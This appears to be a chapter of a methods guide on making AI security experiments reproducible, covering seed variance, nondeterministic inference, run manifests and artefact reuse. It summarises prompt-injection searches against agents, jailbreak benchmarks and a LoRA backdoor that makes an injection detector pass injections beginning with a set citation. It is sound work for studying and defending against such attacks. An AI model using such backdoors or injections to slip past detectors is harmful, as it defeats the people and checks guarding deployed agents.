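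A shared seed can also create a false result. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied whether different defences fail on the same requests. In an earlier version of their work, the searches against different defences drew from the same random stream. When two defences neither rejected any candidate prompts nor changed the search's objective, their searches produced the same prompts, so the defences appeared to fail together. The researchers now give every combination of defence, request and repeat its own seed, and they check the final prompts for overlap, which is at most 2% in any comparison.

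### Rankings and thresholds from one seed

Some defences try to make a published language model resistant to later fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a moderation model flags, so lower is better. They used one seed for the main comparison to save computing time, and RepNoise beat BECON in four of the attacker's settings. They then reran the two settings with the widest margins, using three seeds.

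| Attacker's setting | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise did better only on the seed used in the main comparison. At 20 epochs, averaging over three seeds puts BECON ahead by 6.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 8.6, so it doesn't establish that BECON is better there. The results do show that RepNoise is much less stable, although three runs give only a rough idea of how unstable. For normally distributed results, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the estimate.

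Nguyen and colleagues chose these two settings because their own method had lost there. The results in the settings where BECON won still come from a single seed, so a lucky run for BECON would have gone unnoticed. Rerunning every setting, or a random selection of them, would have been fairer.

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used a search algorithm to look for prompt injections against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They compared two rules for deciding whether the search had reached a new state. They counted detector alerts as findings, and estimated that 70% to 90% were false alarms. Over five seeds, the number of findings per run ranged from 0 to 16. One rule averaged 4.6 findings and the other 1.8, but this apparent advantage came from a single run. Under the first rule, seed 42 produced 16 findings and the other four seeds averaged 1.75.

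Several of the paper's other experiments used only seed 42. In one of them, giving the search extra rewards cut the number of findings from 16 to 1, which the paper describes as a 94% collapse. But 16 was by far the highest of the five results without these rewards, so a second run without them would probably have found far fewer. The seed may not be the only cause of the spread in those five results. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves considerable randomness, so repeating the run with seed 42 might not have produced 16 findings again.

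A single seed can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a published language model. The adapters classified prompts as injections or harmless, and the backdoor made them classify any injection that began with a certain citation as harmless. In tests with one seed, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which suggested a sharp threshold.

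Lelle then trained three adapters at every count of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. The average success rate rose from 31% to 94% over this range, with a standard deviation of 22 points at 22 examples. Lelle attributes the spread mainly to which examples were poisoned. This is plausible, but one seed controlled the choice of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the data order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Varying the starting weights and data order while keeping the same 22 poisoned examples would test the explanation.

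### Reporting the best of ten seeds

Suppose a researcher runs a defence with ten seeds and reports only the best result. If the results are normally distributed, the expected best is

∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

standard deviations better than the mean. Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that one result falls below x, so Φ(x)⁹ is the probability that the other nine all do. For a defence with a mean ASR of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the researcher would report about 15%. The bias is 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three seeds and 2.51 for the best of a hundred, so running more seeds makes the reported figure worse.

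The same bias arises when a researcher tries ten equally good settings and keeps the one that scores best. Testing that setting on new seeds removes the bias, because its earlier luck does not carry over. That is why tuning seeds should be separate from evaluation seeds, as Geiping and colleagues kept them.

A real attacker may be able to pick the best of several tries. The attack in *Witches' Brew* starts from eight random points and keeps the poison with the lowest loss on the attacker's own network. This selection is a fair part of the attack because the attacker never sees the victim's network. Lelle's attacker could train ten adapters, test them and publish the most effective one, so the average success rate of 69% with 22 poisoned examples understates the threat. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't use it to choose a seed.

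### Two attacks on the same undefended model

Even if the overall ASR barely changes between runs, the attack may succeed on different requests each time. For each pair of their three runs against undefended Vicuna-7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated φ, the correlation between the two lists of successes and failures. (This φ is not the normal density above.) The values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620.

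This is a correlation and not the share of matching outcomes. If both runs have success rate p, the share of requests whose outcome differs is

2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

With p = 0.74 and φ = 0.62, this is about 15%. Between two runs with no defence, roughly seven of the 100 requests would switch from success to failure and another seven from failure to success. A researcher who adds a defence and finds seven newly blocked requests therefore has little evidence that the defence works. A second undefended run shows how many such changes to expect by chance.

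Comparing the defences with repeated undefended runs also changed the study's main conclusion. The correlations between pairs of defences ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, excluding one defence that blocked nearly everything. No pair exceeded the undefended figure of 0.620 by more than 0.026, which is less than the spread between the undefended runs. The defences are far from independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that any two of them fail together more than repeated attacks on the undefended model do. Without that comparison, the correlations would suggest that the defences share weaknesses.

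Some of the disagreement came from the grader, a language model that judged whether each answer was harmful. When the researchers sent it the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. They therefore had it judge every distinct answer five times and reused the majority verdict for identical answers. To measure the remaining grader noise, they compared two separate sets of judgments on the same answers. These correlated at 0.926 on average, so the attack caused most of the variation. A standard correction for the grader's unreliability would raise the 0.620 correlation only to about 0.67.

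The answers also varied in a way that no seed controlled. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 700 saved prompts through the system again, 6.3% of the answers changed, even though the model always chose its highest-scoring continuation.

### Why temperature zero still varies

A language model generates text one token (word fragment) at a time by scoring every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring one. This choice involves no randomness for a seed to control, so the answer should be the same each time.

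The scores themselves can change, however, because computers round after each addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Each score in a language model depends on many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts. The fastest way to split them depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, so the order of addition may change when other users send more requests. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and all later text then builds on a different token.

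*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that when a model is only generating text, its computations give identical results for identical batches, so differences between runs don't come from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. Conde and colleagues likewise found that repeating a run exactly on six image generators gave bit-identical pictures. For most of the models, however, moving a request from a batch of one to a larger batch changed nearly every picture, even with the same prompt and seed. Switching to another type of GPU had an effect of similar size.

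Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The company then replaced the key operations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

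These differences can affect benchmark scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a small mathematics competition set had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation was about one point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations were zero and 0.12 points, respectively. Reasoning models are affected most because their long answers offer more chances for two tokens to switch rank.

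For an attack success rate averaged over several hundred short trials, the effect is probably small compared with the variation in the attack itself. It matters more when researchers compare runs trial by trial, or when a changed token leads an agent to make a different tool call.

### The price of batch invariance

In the company's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests by default and 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version. A better attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% slower than the default. Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, soon added a deterministic mode based on the same work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for two of its three attention routines. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the workloads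 differed.

SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. When the mode launched in September 2025, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs. Conde and colleagues report that SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, now include batch-invariant computation. Newer schemes try to reduce the slowdown. One, LLM-42, generates text by the fast route, checks it against the reproducible result and goes back if the two differ. Conde and colleagues knew of no comparable fix tested on image generators.

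Someone who can't install batch-invariant software can do the arithmetic in 32 bits instead. This makes rounding errors much smaller but does not fix the order of addition, so a near-tie can still resolve differently between runs. Even with batch-invariant software, a different GPU or software version may produce different numbers.

Training needs settings beyond the seed because some of its operations let processor cores add their results in whatever order they finish. To make reinforcement learning repeatable on Qwen3-8B, the SGLang developers and their partners had to choose an older attention routine, turn on deterministic modes in two libraries, and fix how the GPUs exchange and add their results. Two runs then produced identical curves. A harness that sets only the seed would leave all of these settings unfixed.

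Exact repeatability is most useful for debugging and for checks that require two runs to be identical. It does not make an attack success rate (ASR) more accurate. If a deployed agent's answers vary with server load, one repeatable answer per task is only a single sample of its behaviour, so several ordinary runs give a better estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

### What remains possible with hosted models

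Researchers who test a model through a company's service can't choose the batch size or the GPU. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed usually can't remove the effects of either, even when the service accepts one. A seed also can't keep a web page or database unchanged between runs, or stop the company from replacing the model.

Researchers still control the harness. Separate seeds can fix the tasks, the injected texts and the random choices in the attacker's search. Simulated tools with a fixed starting state, like AgentDojo's mock bank, keep changes in the outside world from affecting the results. Researchers can also alternate defended and undefended trials, so that a change in the service affects both about equally.

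Saved runs allow some exact repetition. A fixed scorer, such as one that compares bank balances, always gives the same verdict on a saved trace. Researchers can also send a saved context, meaning everything the model had received up to a certain step, back to the model many times and count how often it makes the tool call the attacker wanted. This shows how close a single success or failure was to going the other way. They can replay the rest of the trace only while the model keeps making the same calls, because a new call has no saved output.

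For the ASR itself, the only option is to repeat whole trials and report the spread. As with the cases in *Witches' Brew*, adding new tasks usually reduces the error more than repeating the same ones. Some repeats are still necessary, including at least one extra run of the undefended agent, to show how much the results vary with the defence unchanged.

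## Recording exact commands, configurations and results

Repeating a trial is informative only if the researcher knows which conditions stayed the same. Two runs with the same name in a results table can differ in their code, settings, data and model, as well as the seed. Most of these details are easy to save during a run but hard to recover a month later.

### What a command leaves out

A complete record includes the command typed to start the run, the resolved configuration and the environment. The resolved configuration is the full list of settings the program used after combining the defaults in its code with configuration files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and the typed options. The environment includes the program's libraries, hardware and network access. The harness keeps all of this in the manifest and saves what happened in each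 trial as a trace.

Suppose a researcher tests a defence with this invented command:

```
python run.py --attack badnets --defence fine-pruning --seed 7
```

The harness writes this manifest:

```
status      complete, exit code 0
started     2026-11-14 09:12 UTC
directory   /work/bench-old
variables   BENCH_EPOCHS=100, API_KEY=[removed]
resolved    epochs=100, rate_drops=[100,200,300], poison=0.05
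code        commit 4e1c9a2, 1 file edited (changes saved)
data        training set 9b07..., poison list c41d...
software    Python 3.12.4, PyTorch 2.6.0, driver 560.35
hardware    1 x A100
```

The command contains three settings, but the result depends on many more. This harness trains for 400 epochs by default, and the variable BENCH_EPOCHS lowers that to 100. The learning rate is scheduled to drop at epochs 100, 200 and 300, so training ends before any drop takes effect, as happened with BackdoorBench's schedule override. A colleague who types the same command on a machine without that variable will train for 400 epochs and get a better model. The manifest also records that the run used an old copy of the project in which someone had edited a file.

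*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examines the researchers' own defence, CASCADE, which screens text on its way to a tool-using model and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. They wanted to know which score had triggered a referral in a test on 5,000 texts, but the released code contained four candidates: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The deployment files set the score to 0.42, and environment variables could override the setting.

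They worked out the threshold used in the run from its output. One step in the program capped certain scores at 0.05 below the threshold, and another raised certain scores to 0.02 below it. In the output, 158 texts scored 0.31 and 88 scored 0.34, both of which imply a threshold of 0.36. The deployment files, which a careful reader would probably have trusted most, did not match the run.

A line in a manifest would have settled that question but not explained the blocking. A calibration component supplied new thresholds for every request and behaved differently while warming up. The blocking threshold stopped 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the other 4,952. CASCADE blocked twelve texts early in the run but only referred identical copies later. When a setting can change during a run, the trace of each trial has to include the value used in that trial.

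### The fields of a manifest

A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full arguments | One run had an option that the other lacked |
| Working directory | The harness read an old copy of the project |
| Environment variables, with secrets removed | A forgotten variable overrode a setting |
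| Resolved configuration | A default changed, or two settings conflict |
| Code commit and uncommitted changes | The published code is not the code that ran |
| Data and prompt hashes | The data, poison list or system prompt changed |
| Package and driver versions | An update changed a default or the arithmetic |
| Hardware | Different processors rounded differently |
| Seeds | The runs drew different targets or starting weights |
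| Model identifier | The compared runs used different models |
| Date | A hosted model or web page changed between runs |
| Exit status | The run crashed before the last trial |

A recorded commit and list of changes would have shown which of Sabre's four code versions matched its published experiments. Data hashes can catch subtler faults, such as data that changes during an experiment. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) attacked agents that operate a web browser and recorded two apparent successes in 158 multi-step trials. Both came from a banking task whose correct balance had changed partway through. Saban excluded that task, which left no successes in 140 trials.

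A model's name may not identify the exact version used. CASCADE's optional reviewer ran as "llama3:latest", a label that the supplier can attach to a different file at any time. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recorded the file's hash, so later users can check whether they have the same model.

The environment fields should record conditions the harness has verified, since these can differ from what its designer intended. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had told models in several cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the live internet. A harness can try to reach an outside address before the first trial and record whether the attempt succeeded.

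### Why the harness should write the record

In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) audited their own published results. Their program, Tantular Cyber, scans code for vulnerabilities and uses a small language model on the user's computer to explain them. They had reported that 57% of the explanations were grounded, meaning that every line and identifier cited in the explanation appeared in the material given to the model.

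They could not reproduce that figure. They had not kept the individual explanations, and the harness had recorded the wrong commit. It noted the commit only at the end of the run, by which time the code was at a commit that did not exist when the run began. It also discarded the warning about uncommitted changes.

Ollama, which served the models, also converted two of them to new files when it first loaded them during a comparison. It used the old files for the first requests and the new files for the rest. The harness had hashed the files only at the start, so the original report listed the old ones. For one model, the new file was identical to Tantular's own weights, so the comparison was then testing Tantular against itself. A researcher recording the models by hand would have listed the intended ones and missed the change.

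Ghifiardi and Rachman now plan to take a hash before and after every response, exclude any response where the hash changed or is missing, and mark that run incomplete. The harness will record the code version at the start and end of each run and will not resume a run if the version has changed. They have not yet reported results under these rules.

Refusing to resume an interrupted run can waste computing time, but resuming it can make the result invalid, which is worse. If a run stops after 500 of 1,000 trials and the researcher adjusts the defence before continuing, the final attack success rate (ASR) is an average across two defences, not a measurement of either one.

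A partial run can give a misleading result even when nothing else changes. Suppose a harness runs 100 attacks in file order, and 5% of the first 60 succeed but 40% of the last 40 do. The full attack success rate (ASR) is 19%, but if the harness crashes after the sixtieth attack and reports only the completed trials, the ASR is 5%. A simple safeguard is to write the manifest before the first trial with the status "incomplete" and change the status only after the last one, so a crashed run stays labeled incomplete.

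### Scoring old runs again

Traces let researchers correct a scorer without running the models again, as Junjie Chen did with the archived τ-bench conversations. To make this possible, the traces need to include the full prompt, every tool call with its arguments and output, the defence's decisions, the final answer and the final state of the environment. The benchmark that Shaw audited had saved none of these.

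Ghifiardi and Rachman had kept enough detail from two other runs to rescore them. They first reproduced the rates in the old reports for all six sets of outputs. They then looked at a shorter prompt that had apparently raised the share of grounded explanations from 56% to 72%. With the shorter prompt, eight of the 80 explanations made no checkable reference to the code, and the original formula had left these out, giving 52/72. Counting them as failures gives 52/80, or 65%, so part of the apparent improvement came from excluding them.

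The CASCADE records allowed a similar correction. CASCADE blocked 23 of the 1,521 harmless texts in the test and referred another 155 to a person, so its false-positive rate is 1.5% if only blocks count and 11.7% if referrals count too. The share of attacks caught rises from 0.8% to 94.8% when referrals are included. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could report both versions because they had saved whether each text was blocked, referred or allowed. Most papers on such defences do not state which version they use. The records also showed that CASCADE referred 68.5% of all the texts to a person, which would be impractical in most deployments.

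They found an invalid comparison in the same way. They had tested CASCADE's rules alone and then the whole system, to see what the other parts added. But the two tests had loaded different rule modules, so the rules flagged 2,216 texts alone and 3,707 inside the system.

Rescoring can correct a verdict, but it can't change what happened during the trial. Researchers have to rerun the trial if the harness called the wrong model or never delivered the attack, if an answer stopped at a length limit, or if a different decision by the defence would have changed what the agent did next.

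Researchers can't rescore results using a value that the harness didn't save. CASCADE saved the score from one stage but based its decisions on a combined score, which it didn't save. In 1,552 cases it recorded that the combined score was below the referral threshold, but in 1,030 of these the saved score was 0.36 or higher. Researchers therefore can't use the records to work out how CASCADE would have performed with a different threshold, such as 0.40.

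### How often published code still works

Most readers have only the artefacts, meaning the code and data that researchers publish. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues looked for artefacts from 744 machine-learning papers published at the four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They allowed each artefact an hour of set-up and debugging and up to ten hours of training. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

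The researchers found code for 298 papers (40%). Of these artefacts, 56% did not run, 4% gave different results and 20% gave the published results. The rest ran but lacked necessary arguments or useful output. One program that was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". The researchers reproduced results from 59 papers, or 8% of the total. A user with more than an hour would probably get further. When code fails to run, readers can't easily check the undefended run or the scorer, though the failure doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

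A manifest would help with many of the faults. The most common was a missing or outdated package version. Only 28% of the artefacts worked without changes, and 13% came with no instructions beyond a title. Olszewski and colleagues recommend giving the exact commands, step by step, and asking a non-expert to try them.

Some conferences have committees that run the artefacts of accepted papers and award badges. The study compared the share of papers with available code before and after 2020, when the first of the four conferences introduced such a committee, and found no significant difference (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence that review has no effect, because the comparison covers only three years of review and the other three conferences had no committee during that time. Reviewed artefacts ran more often, but researchers whose code works may be more willing to submit it.

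In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, the same group (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues) later examined 2,009 papers on all security topics from four more applied conferences. They found artefacts for 579 papers and could run 35% of these artefacts. Only 78 papers (3.9%) had an artefact that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results. For machine-learning papers, 39% of the artefacts ran.

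Two of these conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had review committees. At ACSAC, reviewed artefacts were more likely to run than unreviewed ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so it is unclear whether review helped there. ACSAC's committee spends a month working through problems with the researchers, while WiSec's tries the code and reports the outcome. This may explain the difference, but the conferences also differ in size and subject.

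A badge does not guarantee that the code will keep working. Of 22 artefacts with the highest badge, which certifies that a committee reproduced the results, 24% did not run. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 artefacts with that badge and succeeded with 43. Of the rest, some were missing or incomplete, some needed resources that are hard to obtain, and some failed to run within an hour. Packaging a program and its libraries in one file, called a container image, makes the program less dependent on later updates. Researchers need to publish the image as well as the instructions for building it, because Olszewski and colleagues found several sets of build instructions that no longer worked.

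### Hosted models that change

A container can't preserve a model that runs on a company's servers, because the company can change the model or the filters around it and keep the name. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that a popular jailbreak template succeeded on 90% of harmful requests against Vicuna, an open model, but on none against two GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so well known. Anyone with Vicuna's files can still reproduce the 90% result, but an earlier success against the GPT models might no longer be reproducible.

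For a hosted model, the harness should save the most specific version name available, the time of each request and any version information in the reply. It can also send a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of a run. A large difference between the two sets of answers suggests that the service changed during the run, although ordinary variation in the answers will hide small changes.

Results can differ greatly between versions of a model. Saban cites Anthropic's own test of prompt injection in a browser, where the attack success rate was 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. A result for "Claude Sonnet" without a version number would mean very little.

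Saban also checked whether outsiders could still reproduce the main results of six papers on attacks against computer-using agents. Saban counted four papers that had both a retired target model and unreleased attack texts. This is somewhat overstated, because Saban's table marks the target model as wholly unavailable for only one of the four and partly available for the other three. None of the six had fully released its optimised attack texts, although one had released the model that generates them.

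Later results are hard to interpret without the original attack texts. Saban wrote new attacks from the descriptions in several of these papers, and they failed in all 40 trials against two newer models. Saban thinks the handwritten attacks were probably weaker than the originals, but the experiment can't rule out that the models had improved.

JailbreakBench offers a partial remedy by storing the attacks themselves, which every submission must include. Each entry contains the prompt, the model's response, the verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries it used. Researchers can send the same prompt to a new model or give the old response to a new judge, even if the original model is no longer available. The default judge is also an open model, unlike GPT-4, which OpenAI can change. The two judges agreed with human experts about equally often, 90.7% of the time for the open model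 and 90.3% for GPT-4.

Stored prompts are less useful for testing a new defence. In one test, an automated search found prompts that worked on 80% of requests against undefended Vicuna. The same prompts worked on 4% when a defence garbled several copies of each prompt and took a vote. Chao and colleagues point out that the 4% is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the attack was not adapted to the defence.

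### Cost, credentials and usable attacks

Keeping records mostly takes work up front, to build the recording into the harness. A manifest takes up a few kilobytes. Traces are larger, but at an assumed 100 kilobytes each, those for all 949 attacked tasks in AgentDojo would take up about 95 megabytes. The ten-item reporting checklist that ends Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's audit requires no new experiments. Keeping old code running for years takes more work, and Olszewski and colleagues note that funding often ends before then.

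Leaked credentials are a more serious concern. Passwords and access keys can appear in environment variables, typed commands and the files that an agent reads. Replacing a password with its hash isn't safe, because an outsider can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. Recording only a short list of approved variables is safer than recording everything and removing the secrets afterwards, because automatic removal is imperfect. Ghifiardi and Rachman tested their automatic removal on 27 disguised forms of secrets and list four known gaps. Benchmark developers can reduce the risk further by putting only fake credentials in their mock environments and searching the records for real ones before release.

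Complete traces can also contain working attacks. Chao and colleagues defended publishing theirs, arguing that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and that developers could train models to resist the published prompts. These arguments were reasonable for a set of 100 text requests in 2024, but they are weaker for an attack that makes a current agent send money or steal files, because the harm comes from the action rather than from information that is available elsewhere.

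Staged release is a compromise between publishing working attacks immediately and withholding them. Chao and colleagues gave their prompts and results to leading AI companies before making them public. HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, released its attack strings after the paper first came out. A team could publish the code, scores and harmless traces at once, give the working attacks to the affected companies and a few independent testers, and publish the attacks after a set date. If the team publishes a hash of the attack file with the paper, readers can later confirm that the released attacks are the ones it used. However, the delay means a company may retire the target model before outsiders can test the attacks on it.

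### Registering a test in advance

Even a perfect manifest describes only its own run. If a researcher tried ten settings and published one, readers can't tell from its manifest that the other nine were tried. A dated registration reduces this problem because the researcher states the main measure, the number of runs, the rules for excluding trials and the criterion for success before seeing any results.

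Ghifiardi and Rachman used such a rule for the shorter prompt. They would adopt a change only if it met several conditions, including that no ordinary quality check got worse in more than one paired case, net of improvements. The shorter prompt seemed to improve grounding, but the advice on fixing the vulnerability got worse in 12 cases and better in none, so they rejected the prompt. Without the rule, they could have reported the rise from 56% to 72% as a success.

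The team plans to freeze and hash the protocol for its next experiment before any candidate runs. An independent evaluator will set the required improvement, and the team will report an unclear result as inconclusive instead of adding runs until it becomes significant. The paper contains no results from this experiment yet.

The date of a registered prediction has to be credible. Xu and colleagues, for example, host their own predictions, so outsiders have to trust them about the dates. A public registry, or a hash posted somewhere the researchers can't edit, would remove the need for that trust. Registration doesn't improve a weak attack or a faulty scorer, and researchers may still depart from the plan for good reasons, provided they say so.

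Registering a plan in advance also makes missing tests visible. Saban had registered a comparison on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which some earlier papers had attacked, but Anthropic withdrew the whole Claude 3 family before Saban could run the test. Because the comparison was in the plan, Saban had to explain why it was missing.
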